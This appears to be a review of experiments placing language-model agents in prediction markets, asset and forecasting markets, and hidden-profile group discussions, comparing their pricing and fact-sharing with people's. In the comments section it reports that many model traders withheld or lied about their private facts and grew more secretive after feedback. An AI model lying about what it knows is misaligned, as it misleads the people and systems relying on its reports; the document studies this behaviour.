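3. Trader 3 sees that A and B are true and needs to find out about C. If C were false, trader 2 would have known from the first price that B was true. With A and B true and C false, the answer would be Yes, and trader 2 would have raised the price to 1. Since trader 2 left it alone, C must be true. All three facts are true, the answer is No, and trader 3 lowers the price to 0.

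Trader 2 makes no trade, and neither does trader 1 if the market opens at 0.50. In that case, trader 3 has to draw the right conclusion from the other two not trading.

Galanis uses a test from Ostrovsky's paper to show that this market does not deadlock like the one with the coins, although it looks similar because traders 1 and 2 both start from 50%. The test assigns a number of votes to each thing a trader might see. If the total is positive whenever the security pays and negative whenever it does not, the security is separable. In this market, a trader who sees two true facts gets −1 vote, one who sees a true and a false fact gets 4, and one who sees two false facts gets −10. The totals are −3 when all three facts are true, 7 when exactly two are, −2 when only one is, and −30 when none is. No assignment of votes meets this condition for the matching coins.

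Trader 3's reasoning also requires trust in trader 2. Suppose that when C is false, trader 2 makes the necessary inference only half the time and otherwise leaves the price alone. An unchanged price is then twice as likely when C is true as when it is false, so trader 3 should put the probability of Yes at 0.33 rather than 0. If trader 2 never makes such inferences, trader 3 learns nothing about C from the unchanged price, and 0.50 is the best price available.

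The puzzle is common enough that the models have probably seen it in training. When Galanis asked each one about it in a separate session, they described it fairly accurately. But judging by their comments in the market, none of them noticed they were facing the same puzzle.

### Twelve teams and 4,076 markets

The experiment began in January 2026 with eight models, which made up the twelve teams. The weakest was Gemma 3 4B, a small model that Galanis ran on a local computer, and the strongest was Gemini 3 Flash. The others were Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Claude Haiku.

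Each trader started with £1,000. The markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, so each trader had one, two or three turns. Galanis also varied the starting price, whether traders could post public comments, and whether the instructions told them to maximise profit in the current round or over the whole market. These settings and the four versions of the question made 144 combinations for each team, or 1,728 markets across all teams. A coding error added 44 more, which Galanis kept, for a total of 1,772.

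He then ran another 1,728 markets in which the traders first read a summary of the earlier results. In April 2026 he added 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using three single-model teams and one mixed team.

### How often the price reached the answer

In the first wave, the median probability that the final price implied for the correct answer was about 98% in the Easy and Medium versions, about 75% in the Hard version and about 50% in the Very Hard version. The mean log error across the wave was 5.18, compared with a median of 0.09, because the final prices in some markets put almost all the probability on the wrong answer.

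Galanis classified the markets by their final price to compare the January and April models. He counted a market as having aggregated its information if the price ended within 0.1 of the truth, and as confidently wrong if it ended more than 0.9 away. The table leaves out markets that ended in between.

| Version | Teams | Aggregated | Ended near 0.50 | Confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | All January teams | 68.5% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
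| Easy | Four most capable January teams | 66.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Easy | April teams | 80.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Medium | All January teams | 69.3% | 4.6% | 15.2% |
| Medium | Four most capable January teams | 86.8% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| Medium | April teams | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Hard | All January teams | 44.0% | 8.3% | 26.4% |
| Hard | Four most capable January teams | 43.8% | 8.3% | 16.0% |
| Hard | April teams | 51.4% | 8.3% | 18.8% |
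| Very Hard | All January teams | 18.7% | 37.6% | 30.3% |
| Very Hard | Four most capable January teams | 22.2% | 56.2% | 9.0% |
| Very Hard | April teams | 16.7% | 66.0% | 10.4% |

The April teams' perfect record in the Medium version is weak evidence that they combined their information, because the last trader already knew the answer. The Easy version is better evidence, because a last trader who ignored the others would leave the price at 0.75, and four in five April markets ended above 0.90. Some of those prices may have resulted from oversized trades like the one in the transcript rather than from sound inference.

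In the Very Hard version, the newer models did no better at finding the answer. Only 16.7% of their markets aggregated, and 66% ended near 0.50. But they made far fewer confident errors than the January teams as a whole. Galanis concludes that greater capability made the models indecisive rather than confidently wrong, which protects the traders' money but doesn't help anyone who wants to learn the answer from the price.

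Indecision can be reasonable, though, because a trader who doubts that the others can solve the puzzle should stay closer to 0.50. These teams' performance would justify that doubt. Final prices don't show whether a model is unable to make the inference or could make it but doesn't trust the others. An experimenter could tell which by replacing traders 1 and 2 with programs that always follow the theory, and telling trader 3 that they do.

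In the Hard version, confident errors did not give way to indecision. Almost a fifth of the April markets ended confidently wrong, slightly more than among the four most capable January teams, and the share ending near 0.50 did not change. The early fall in price may explain these errors. A trader who takes any large fall as a sign that one of the facts is false will push the price towards 0, even though the answer is Yes. Galanis did not test this explanation, but the traders' written reasons could be used to check it.

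### Capability and losses

Among the January teams, greater capability mainly prevented extreme errors. Galanis measured each team's capability by averaging its models' scores on the Artificial Analysis index, which Hashemi and colleagues also used for the song experiment. Team averages ranged from 7 to 46. Each additional point was associated with a fall of 0.22 in the mean log error, or 8.6 over the whole range, but with no detectable change in the median market's error.

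Most of the traders lost money. The average trader lost £46, but with perfect play would have gained £25 at the market maker's expense. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that made a profit. More capable traders did better, but traders did worse when the average capability in their market was higher.

Earnings also depended on trading position. On average, trader 1 lost an estimated £58 and trader 2 an estimated £100, while trader 3 gained an estimated £20. The theory also predicts that the last trader earns the most, but it predicts an average profit for all three. Large, overconfident early trades would produce this pattern, because a later trader can profit by correcting them.

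### Comments, extra rounds, instructions and feedback

Allowing public comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, although the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 0.8 in the mean log error. In principle, traders could use comments to solve even the Very Hard version at once, since any two who honestly reported their facts would reveal all three.

Ostrovsky's theory also implies that comments should make no difference, in this case because the price should already reflect everything the traders know. That cannot explain the result in the harder markets, where the price often failed to do so and honest comments could have helped a lot. The traders competed for profit, and many of them kept their facts to themselves. In the transcript, all three wrote that Yes was more likely than the price implied, and none mentioned the fact it knew. Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash classify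 each comment as revealing the trader's signal, withholding it or lying about it. Traders withheld or lied more in the three harder versions than in the Easy one. He estimated the effect of comments as an average over all four versions, so a benefit in one of them could also have gone undetected.

Extra rounds gave traders more chances to correct a wrong price, but Galanis found no significant improvement. The evidence against an improvement is weaker for six rounds than for nine, so giving each trader a second turn may help a little. Six-round markets had a mean log error 1.8 lower than three-round markets, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 2 or more. In the Hard version, the share of markets with a log error above 20 fell from 26% with three rounds to 12% with six, then rose to 18% with nine.

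Telling traders to think about the whole market instead of the current round also had no detectable effect. This result is informative in the Very Hard version, where the experiment could have detected a change of about half the median log error. In the Hard version, the experiment might not have detected an effect even if the instruction had made the typical market perfectly accurate.

The starting price made little difference on average, but in the Very Hard version the worst markets were worse when they started closer to the truth. The correct answer there is No, so the closest starting price is 0.30, and trader 1 should raise it to 0.50. Later traders could easily mistake that purchase for evidence for Yes and push the price further from the truth, which might explain the result.

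Feedback did not help either. The summary given to traders included the capability scores of everyone in their market and general findings, for example that trading third was the most profitable and that comments did not affect accuracy. It did not explain how to infer other traders' facts from prices, so little in it could have improved their reasoning. It did make them more secretive, as the odds of a less honest type of comment more than doubled and private notes grew longer relative to public comments. Galanis ran the markets with feedback after the first wave rather than assigning feedback at random, but he used the same model versions.

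### Do the traders plan ahead?

Galanis looked at when traders revealed their facts for signs that they were planning ahead. A trader who expects to trade again has a reason to keep a fact private, because others could use it to move the price first. That reason disappears after the trader's last turn. In a six-round market, trader 1 has its last turn in round 4, trader 2 in round 5 and trader 3 in round 6. Galanis therefore expected traders who plan ahead to become more open at those points.

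The traders did not follow this pattern. Comments became more honest in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where trader 3 still had another turn after round 6. Traders 1 and 2 became only slightly more open on their own last turns, or not at all. Galanis suggests that the models treated rounds 3, 6 and 9 as possible endings because the experiment used markets of those lengths, instead of working out which turn would be their last.

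Galanis acknowledges another possible explanation. Trader 3 always trades in rounds 3, 6 and 9, and may simply be more open than the others. The sample prompt gives only the length of the current market, so a model in a nine-round market would have little reason to think the market might end after six rounds. Either way, traders did not adjust their honesty to how many turns they had left.

This is weaker evidence against planning than it seems. Revealing a fact on the last turn doesn't change a trader's earnings, so even a trader who plans perfectly might not reveal it. The test works only if models prefer to be honest when honesty doesn't affect their earnings. A better test would also pay traders for the accuracy of the final price, which would give them a reason to reveal what they know on their last turn.

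### Whether models reach the same depth as people

Galanis argues that the markets fail at about the depth where human reasoning about others usually fails. In the Easy version, a trader needs to infer only one other trader's fact. In the Hard version, a trader must make inferences about two traders, and in the Very Hard version, trader 3 must work out what trader 2 would have concluded from trader 1's price.

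He relies on earlier studies for the human side of the comparison. When Weber ran the dirty-faces game in 2001, almost everyone solved the simplest case, but performance fell considerably when the solution required more steps. Kneeland estimated in 2015 that 93% of people choose rationally, but only 44% reason to a third level about other people's rationality and 22% to a fourth.

The similarity is suggestive, but Galanis did not test it directly. No people traded in his markets, and he did not measure how many steps of reasoning any individual model could manage. The four versions also differ in ways other than depth. In the Hard version, good news lowers the price. In the Very Hard version, each trader has to track two facts, and a third true fact turns a Yes into a No. Any of these could confuse a model that can reason several steps about what others know.

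Each version also had only one set of true facts. A team that tended to push prices up would look skilled in the Easy and Hard versions, where the answer is Yes, and poor in the Very Hard version, where it is No. The least capable teams did something like this, with prices drifting towards 0.75 in both the Hard and Very Hard versions. Galanis attributes their apparent success in the Hard version to noisy trading. Repeating the Very Hard market with exactly two true facts, which would make the answer Yes, would show how much of the failure in that version comes from such tendencies.

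The number of markets also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 1,772 markets in the first wave came from only twelve teams, and markets run with the same team tend to be similar. When Galanis accounts for this, he cannot distinguish the mean error in the Hard version from the mean error in either the Medium or the Very Hard version. The medians do differ clearly from one version to the next, but that comparison treats the markets as independent.

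Results from the mixed teams are also harder to interpret because each model always traded in the same position. In the most capable mixed team, for example, GPT-5 mini always traded last, so its performance there cannot be separated from the advantage of that position. Models newer than those of April 2026 may do better in the Very Hard version, but a higher score alone would not show whether they reason more deeply or just rely more on one another.

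## Asset markets with order books and price forecasts

A market price can be wrong even when there is no private information to pool. In laboratory markets, people who have all been told what an asset will pay often buy it for more than twice its worth. Henning and colleagues ran such a market with language models, and *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) reports another in which forecasts alone set the price. Participants in both experiments have the same facts about the asset, so the experiments test only whether a group prices public information correctly. A third experiment, on prediction markets that pay out late, gives each trader private evidence, so it also tests aggregation.

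### An asset worth exactly 14

In Henning and colleagues' market, each share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, which averages 0.7. Cash earns 5% interest per period. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The fundamental value, meaning the expected worth of a share's future payments, is

0.7 / 0.05 = 14

because 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 per period. The buyback keeps the value constant to the end. In the last period, a share brings in 14.7 on average (the buyback and one dividend), which is worth 14.7/1.05 = 14 at the start of that period. The same calculation then gives 14 for the period before, and so on back to the first.

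In every period, traders can submit limit orders, which state the most they would pay for a share or the least they would accept. A program collects the orders and picks the single price at which the most shares change hands.

A trader might still pay 20 for a share. Twenty units of cash would earn 1.00 in interest and the share earns only 0.70, so the buyer breaks even if the price rises by 0.30 in the next period. A trader who expects others to pay 22 next period will want to buy at 20, even if everyone knows that the share is worth 14. The price can keep rising while enough traders expect to find a later buyer, but whoever holds the shares at the end gets 14 for each. Economists call a lasting rise above fundamental value a bubble. Smith, Suchanek and Williams showed in 1988 that bubbles form among human traders who know exactly how an asset's payments work.

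Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with 342 people, some from Caltech and some recruited online. The price averaged 31 and peaked at 102.

### How close the models' prices stayed to 14

They then ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market. The typical miss in the table is the root mean squared distance between the price and 14, which gives large misses extra weight.

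| Traders | Average price | Highest price | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.7 | 20 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 14.9 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.4 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 15.2 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 18.2 | 22 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.5 | 20 | 5.1 |
| People | 31.3 | 102 | 20.7 |

The GPT-3.5 figures conflict, because prices that average 16.5 and never exceed 20 cannot differ from 14 by as much as 5.1. By either figure, every model's prices were much closer to 14 than people's were.

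Henning and colleagues call the models' pricing "textbook-rational", a description that fits Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o better than the others. Grok-2's price rose and then crashed, as prices do in human markets, though the bubble was far smaller. Mistral Large also produced a small bubble, and its price fell below 14 in the final rounds. GPT-3.5's price climbed without a crash. Gemini 1.5 Pro sold its shares for less than 14 early on and bid the price back up as the buyback approached, which makes little sense when anyone could buy at the low price and wait for the buyback.

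Even GPT-4o's agents expected prices to rise. Their forecasts for ten periods ahead averaged 17, while the price stayed near 15. If those forecasts had been right, buying would have been slightly more profitable than holding cash. The forecasts could therefore have justified a bubble, but the agents' orders did not produce one.

Henning and colleagues also ran three markets that mixed all six models. The price stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third had a clear bubble, which peaked lower than those in human markets. An agent that started with cash and shares worth 156 and never traded could expect to finish with 156 × 1.05³⁰, or about 674. The models' average final holdings ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, so trading had little effect on their wealth. GPT-4o, which had priced the asset accurately when trading only with copies of itself, finished with slightly less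 than GPT-3.5.

Results from a very similar market suggest that these rankings may not be stable. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) tested 14 models over 20 periods with the same dividends, interest rate and buyback. Their prompt stated that a share was always worth exactly 14. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B kept the price almost exactly at 14. But with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the price was typically off by 4.3, six times what Henning and colleagues found. It was typically off by 5.3 with GPT-4o, and by more than 10 with Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o Mini.

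Ouyang and Sui had another model rate the agents' private notes, and when the price was above 14 the notes contained more talk of buying an overpriced share to resell it, so these bubbles did not come only from miscalculating the value. The agents also tended to forecast further rises after a price rise. The two studies differ in instructions, length and how much price history each prompt contains, and it is unclear which of these differences made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o less accurate.

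### When forecasts set the price

Saxena and colleagues rebuilt an experiment that Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues published in 2008 with human participants. Six participants each advise a pension fund, and their only task is to forecast the price of a stock for 50 periods. The funds trade automatically, buying more when their adviser's forecast is higher. If *F* is the average of the six forecasts for the next period, the price in the current period is

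*p* = (*F* + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects the 5% interest rate, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. Participants know the dividend and the interest rate, so they can calculate this value. They also see all past prices, but they do not know the equation, the other forecasts or how many other participants there are.

If all six forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05 = 60 and everyone is right. But if all six keep forecasting 100, the price is 103/1.05, or 98.1, and they are nearly right as well. Each participant earns

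1300 − (1300/49) × error²

points per period, and nothing if the error is 7 or more. Six people who forecast 100 therefore earn 1,204 of the possible 1,300 points for valuing the stock at far more than it is worth.

The forecasts can even be exactly right. If everyone expects a price of 102, the current price is (102 + 3)/1.05 = 100, and the price then reaches 102 if everyone next expects 104.1. The gap between the price and 60 grows by 5% per period, and the rising price makes up for the low dividend. Economists call this a rational bubble, because nobody's forecast is wrong. In this experiment the bubble must end, because the program rejects forecasts above 1,000, a limit that participants learn about only when they try to exceed it.

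A participant who knows the fundamental value gains nothing from it if the others disagree. If five participants keep forecasting 80 and one forecasts the fundamental value of 60, the price is 75.9. The five earn about 850 points each, and the sixth earns none.

In these asset markets, higher forecasts raise the price. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, call this positive feedback and contrast it with markets where producers set their output according to the price they expect. When those producers share a high forecast, they supply more, and the price falls below what they expected.

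### Which models produced bubbles

Saxena and colleagues ran markets with six copies of each of 15 models. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. The table shows results for ten of the models and for the people in the 2008 experiment, with the measures of overpricing converted into prices.

| Participants | Markets | With a bubble | Average price | Average peak |
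|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 |
| OLMO 3 7B Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 60 | 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 |

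Only GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini Flash models settled at or very near the right price of 60 with mostly unbiased forecasts. GPT-4.1's average price was also 60, but the price moved around that level and 81% of its agents made biased forecasts. The other six models that avoided bubbles also didn't settle on the right price, and at least 79% of the agents in each made biased forecasts.

Most of the bubbles grew faster than a rational bubble would, which means the agents were extrapolating a trend rather than correctly forecasting a price path that happened to lead away from 60. The exception was o3, whose bubbles clearly outpaced a rational one in only one of six markets.

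Saxena and colleagues found that bubbles came mainly from models of middling ability. Capable models tended to work out the fundamental value and forecast it. Weaker models extrapolated cautiously, which let the low dividend yield pull the price back. The models in between could fit an accelerating curve to past prices, and they forecast that the acceleration would continue.

An experiment with Qwen3-14B, whose step-by-step reasoning can be turned on or off, supports this account. Bubbles formed in all 20 markets with reasoning on and in none of the 40 with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but prompted the agents to look for curves and compound growth, bubbles formed in 52% of markets. So reasoning made this model's markets less accurate, whereas in the song experiment the reasoning models mostly departed less from their independent choices. Reasoning helps here only if it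 leads the agents to the 60 rather than to a better-fitting curve.

Some models may have recognised the experiment from their training data. When asked, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash identified the 2008 paper from its instructions. But none could say how high the human bubbles went, and they behaved very differently from one another, so they were not simply reproducing the published result. Qwen3-14B, whose results were closest to people's overall, showed no sign of knowing the paper.

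### How capable models adapted to weaker ones

A model that forecasts a price of 60 when trading with copies of itself may forecast differently when trading with other models. Saxena and colleagues put one agent from each of six models into the same market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO 3 7B Think, produced bubbles when trading with their own copies, but 52% of the mixed markets had one. In 12% of the mixed markets, the price was fairly calm for the first 25 periods and then became highly volatile. Results also varied widely at a temperature of 0.3, so randomness in the models' answers was probably not the main cause of the variation.

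The two trend-followers could not have pushed the price so high alone. If GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had kept forecasting 60, the price could never have gone much above 650, but in some of these markets it went well above that.

The researchers placed each of the two more capable models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, in markets with five Qwen3-14B agents to see how it adapted. Both started by forecasting 60, earned little and switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, blending the fundamental value with recent prices before it stopped using the fundamental value. Gemini 3 Flash soon began to predict the other participants' forecasts and based its own forecast on those predictions.

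| Sixth agent | Its points per period | Points per Qwen3-14B agent | Periods for bubble to form | Periods for price to halve after peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash did better than the Qwen3-14B agents and made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini slowed the bubbles but earned less than the agents it was adapting to, so being more capable did not guarantee higher earnings. Gemini 3 Flash may have benefited from knowing the pricing equation, which its explanations sometimes mentioned even though its instructions did not include it. It still earned less than half of the 1,300 points that perfect forecasts would have earned.

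### Why rational pricing and bubbles can both occur

In Henning and colleagues' market, a trader who knows that a share is worth 14 can profit by selling it to someone who pays 20, and the sale helps push the price back down. The guaranteed buyback also sets a date by which the overpricing must end. In Saxena and colleagues' market, participants cannot sell anything, and they earn points for matching the price, whatever the stock is worth. If the others are forecasting 300, a participant who understands that the stock is worth 60 should still forecast close to 300. Knowledge of the fundamental value therefore works against a bubble in the trading market but has little effect in the forecasting market unless most participants act on it together.

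The studies also tested different models, with no overlap between Henning and colleagues' six and Saxena and colleagues' fifteen, so the results cannot be attributed to market design alone. Ouyang and Sui's results show that a buyback and the chance to sell are not enough to keep every model near the fundamental value. GPT-4o Mini, for example, produced one of the worst bubbles in their trading market but none in the forecasting market, the opposite of what one would expect from the difference in rewards.

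### Ten traders with 200 draws each

When all traders have the same facts, a correct price shows only that they used those facts well. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* tests aggregation better, because each of its ten GPT-5.2 traders has a private count of successes in 200 random draws. Each draw has the same probability of success as the event itself, either 5% or 95%, but the traders know only that this probability is between 0% and 100%. A trader who sees 12 successes would estimate it at about 6%.

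Traders in Caleb Maresca's study start with $10,000 each and have ten rounds to trade Yes and No contracts, which pay $1 each if correct. They trade through an order book, a public list of offers that nobody has yet accepted. An offer to buy Yes at $0.06 also appears as an offer to sell No at $0.94, because a Yes buyer paying $0.06 and a No buyer paying $0.94 together supply the $1 that one of them will receive. There is no market maker like Galanis's, so every trade requires another trader to take the other side.

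The standard error of an estimate from *n* draws is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At *p* = 0.05 or 0.95, the standard error is 1.54 percentage points for one trader's 200 draws and 0.49 points for the pooled 2,000, which is smaller by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The average absolute error would be about 1.2 points for one trader's sample and 0.4 points for the pooled sample.

When the event was four days away, the final price missed the true probability by 2.0 points on average. That is about five times the average miss of the pooled estimate, and worse than using the sample of one trader chosen at random. The midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell missed by 2.1 points, so the error did not come just from measuring the price at the final trade.

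Maresca does not compare prices with the pooled estimate, but given how far each was from the truth, the average distance between them must have been between about 1.6 and 2.4 points. The final price was 1.6 points from the traders' average belief, which should itself be close to the pooled estimate. This is because all the samples are the same size, so averaging the ten success rates gives exactly the pooled estimate, and the traders' stated beliefs should be close to their success rates. Averaging the ten traders' estimates would probably have been more accurate than letting them trade.

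The traders' caution may explain part of this. In a published transcript, a trader who put the probability at 6.4% valued a No contract at about $0.94 but offered at most $0.90 for it. Such a trader will not correct a Yes price of 8 or 9 cents. But caution does not explain why the price became less accurate over the ten rounds. That decline suggests that some later trades moved the price away from what the traders collectively knew.

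### When the payout is two years away

Maresca mainly asked what happens when traders have to wait for their money. After trading, they could invest any remaining cash until the event was resolved. A safe investment paid 0.04% over four days and 8% over two years, while a risky one paid an average of 20% over two years.

Suppose the true probability is 5% and the Yes price is 8 cents. A No contract costs $0.92 and is worth $0.95 on average, a return of 3.3%. That is attractive for four days but worse than the safe investment over two years. To match the safe investment's 8% return, a trader could pay at most $0.88 for the No contract, so the Yes price could stay as high as 12 cents without giving anyone a reason to correct it. Maresca's more detailed model predicts a price of about 11.5 cents.

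| | Four days | Two years | Two years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from true probability | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Average distance from traders' average belief | 1.6 points | 2.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 75% | 17% | 62% |

Each column covers 100 markets. The delay made traders far less willing to put money into contracts, and the price moved further from their beliefs. Their private evidence was as good as before, but they had less reason to act on it.

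The average error rose by only 0.72 points, while the model predicts a bias of about 6 points. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. But average error and bias measure different things. If two prices miss the truth by 3 points in opposite directions, raising both by 2 points leaves the average miss at 3. The prices in these markets were already inaccurate without the delay, so the bias towards 50% could be much larger than 0.72 points, though probably well short of 6.

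In the last column, traders also earned 8% interest on the market value of their contracts, similar to a policy that the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have introduced. Interest removed about 83% of the added error and brought most of the money back. The order book improved less, with a final gap of 2.3 cents between the best offers to buy and sell, about twice as wide as in four-day markets with interest.

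## Group discussion when each member holds different facts

Traders have to infer what others know from prices, but members of a group that can talk could tell each other directly. Comments did not help in Galanis's markets, where traders competed and often kept their facts to themselves. In a hidden profile task, members can identify the best option only by combining all their facts. Groups still tend to miss it, even though nobody gains by keeping quiet.

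Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrate the problem with three people, X, Y and Z, choosing between options A and B. There are eleven equally convincing facts:

| | Facts favouring A | Facts favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to everyone | 1 | 4 |
| Known only to X | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to Y | 2 | 0 |
| Known only to Z | 2 | 0 |
| All facts together | 7 | 4 |

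Each person knows three facts for A and four for B, so without discussion everyone would vote for B, the worse option. If each person mentioned just one of their unshared facts, everyone would know five facts for A and four for B, which would be enough to change the vote.

### Why people repeat what everyone knows

Stasser and Titus expected discussion to favour shared facts because more people can bring them up. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to one person comes up 30% of the time, and a fact known to all three members of a group comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). In a group of seven, a fact known to everyone comes up 92% of the time, while a fact known to one person still comes up 30% of the time. They also expected people to mention mainly facts that support the option they already prefer, which here is B.

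In one experiment, 228 students met in groups of four to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight positive attributes and the other two had four each. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups chose A. When each member had read only two of A's positive attributes, seven of 38 groups (18%) did, although the experimenters had warned everyone that others might have different information. All seven included at least two members who preferred A from the start. After the discussion, students remembered more positive attributes of the candidate their group chose, but everyone had already read most of these.

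*Leadership style and the discussion of shared and unshared information* (Larson, Foster-Fishman and Franz, 1998) later confirmed that shared facts come up earlier and more often than unshared ones. *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998) found that only the amount of unshared information discussed affected decision quality. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies found a correlation of 0.56 between pooling unshared facts and decision quality.

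People can hear all the facts and still decide wrongly, because they judge new evidence by whether it fits the preference they started with. Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of human groups would fail for this reason even if their members shared every fact they held.

### Sixty-five tasks for language models

Li and colleagues built a set of 65 hidden profile tasks called HiddenBench. In one of them, four village leaders must evacuate to North Hill, East Town or West City. Everyone knows that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and both places are ready to receive people. Everyone also knows that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, which makes it look like the worst choice. Each leader has one more fact:

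- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

None of these facts alone rules out a destination. The facts about the river and the dam together rule out the bridge, and those about the truck and the fire together rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

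Li and colleagues wrote three tasks themselves and adapted five from human studies. GPT-4.1 generated another 200, and they kept the 57 that agents could usually solve with all the facts but rarely with only their own. At least 80% of GPT-4.1 agents had to choose correctly when given all the facts, and at most 20% when given only the shared facts and one private fact.

The agents take turns to speak, and each sees the earlier messages. Nobody tells them that the others have different facts. Each agent votes before and after the discussion, and accuracy is the share of agents who choose correctly.

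### Accuracy before and after discussion

Li and colleagues ran every task ten times with each of 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. Before discussion, between 8% and 22% of agents chose correctly, depending on the model. Discussion raised the average only to 30.1%. The tasks offer at least three options, so random guessing would have done about as well as these groups.

The models differed greatly in how much they gained from discussion. Discussion raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 45 points to 67%, still 31 points below its score with all the facts, but did not improve GPT-5 Nano's accuracy. A model's skill at solving the tasks alone poorly predicted how well its groups did, and the GPT-5 models did not clearly beat the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini.

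Li and colleagues also gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people recruited online, who had 15 minutes to chat. Each person earned a dollar for a correct final answer and another if the whole group was correct.

| | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

People closed about half the gap between their accuracy alone and their accuracy with all the facts, and GPT-4.1 closed about a third. But Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 89% in another test on apparently the same three tasks, so the GPT-4.1 result doesn't show that people pool facts better than language models in general.

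*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares human groups with groups of models on the Wason task, a logic puzzle in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. It counts a card as unique information if only one member picked it at the start. Human groups again did better, almost always bringing up such cards early, while groups of models often never mentioned them. However, a member's choice of card is an opinion rather than a fact, and may be wrong.

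### Stating facts, asking for them and using them

A group could fail because its members don't state their facts, don't ask for each other's, or don't use what they hear. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed one step of the discussion at a time on 18 of the tasks. In one version, each agent's opening message contained everything it knew. In another, a separate agent summarised each round. They also tested a set of discussion rules, described below.

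| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a summary each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| With all facts in the opening messages | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents nearly always found the answer once all the facts were in the conversation, so their main failure was not stating those facts. Li and colleagues likewise conclude that the models could use information but did not share it.

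That conclusion fits GPT-4.1 better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Summaries can contain only what agents have already said, yet they raised Gemini's accuracy by 54 points. Either the Gemini agents had stated many of the necessary facts and then overlooked them in a long conversation, or the summaries prompted them to say more.

The evidence on whether agents ask for missing facts is weaker because it comes from reading transcripts rather than counting questions. Li and colleagues report that the best models noticed when a fact was new to them and asked for more, while weaker ones quickly agreed on the option that the shared facts favoured. An agent that does not realise the others know different things has little reason to ask and cannot tell which of its own facts are worth mentioning. The prompt also limited every message to one or two sentences, which may have made omissions more likely, although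 agents with many turns had room to state everything.

### Longer discussions and larger groups

More rounds of discussion did little to improve GPT-4.1's accuracy. On three tasks, it was 11% after 5 rounds, 20% after 10, 23% after 15 and 13% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the drop between 15 and 20 rounds is small compared with the variation between runs.

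Larger groups did worse. Discussion added 35 points to accuracy with three agents, 25 with four and less than one with seven. The decline was not steady, with groups of six gaining more than groups of five, and each size above four had only five tasks. Some decline is to be expected because the instructions for generating the tasks require every private fact to be necessary, so a single omission can hide the answer. If each fact had an 80% chance of coming up, three agents would share all of theirs 51% of the time and seven agents only 21%.

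### Prompts and discussion rules

Most changes to the prompt made little difference. GPT-4.1 scored 23% with the original prompt, between 20% and 24% when told to cooperate, and 22% when asked to think step by step. When told to be confrontational, the agents never reached a majority for the right answer. Telling them that others might have different information raised accuracy to 37%, and telling them to share everything they knew raised it to 47%.

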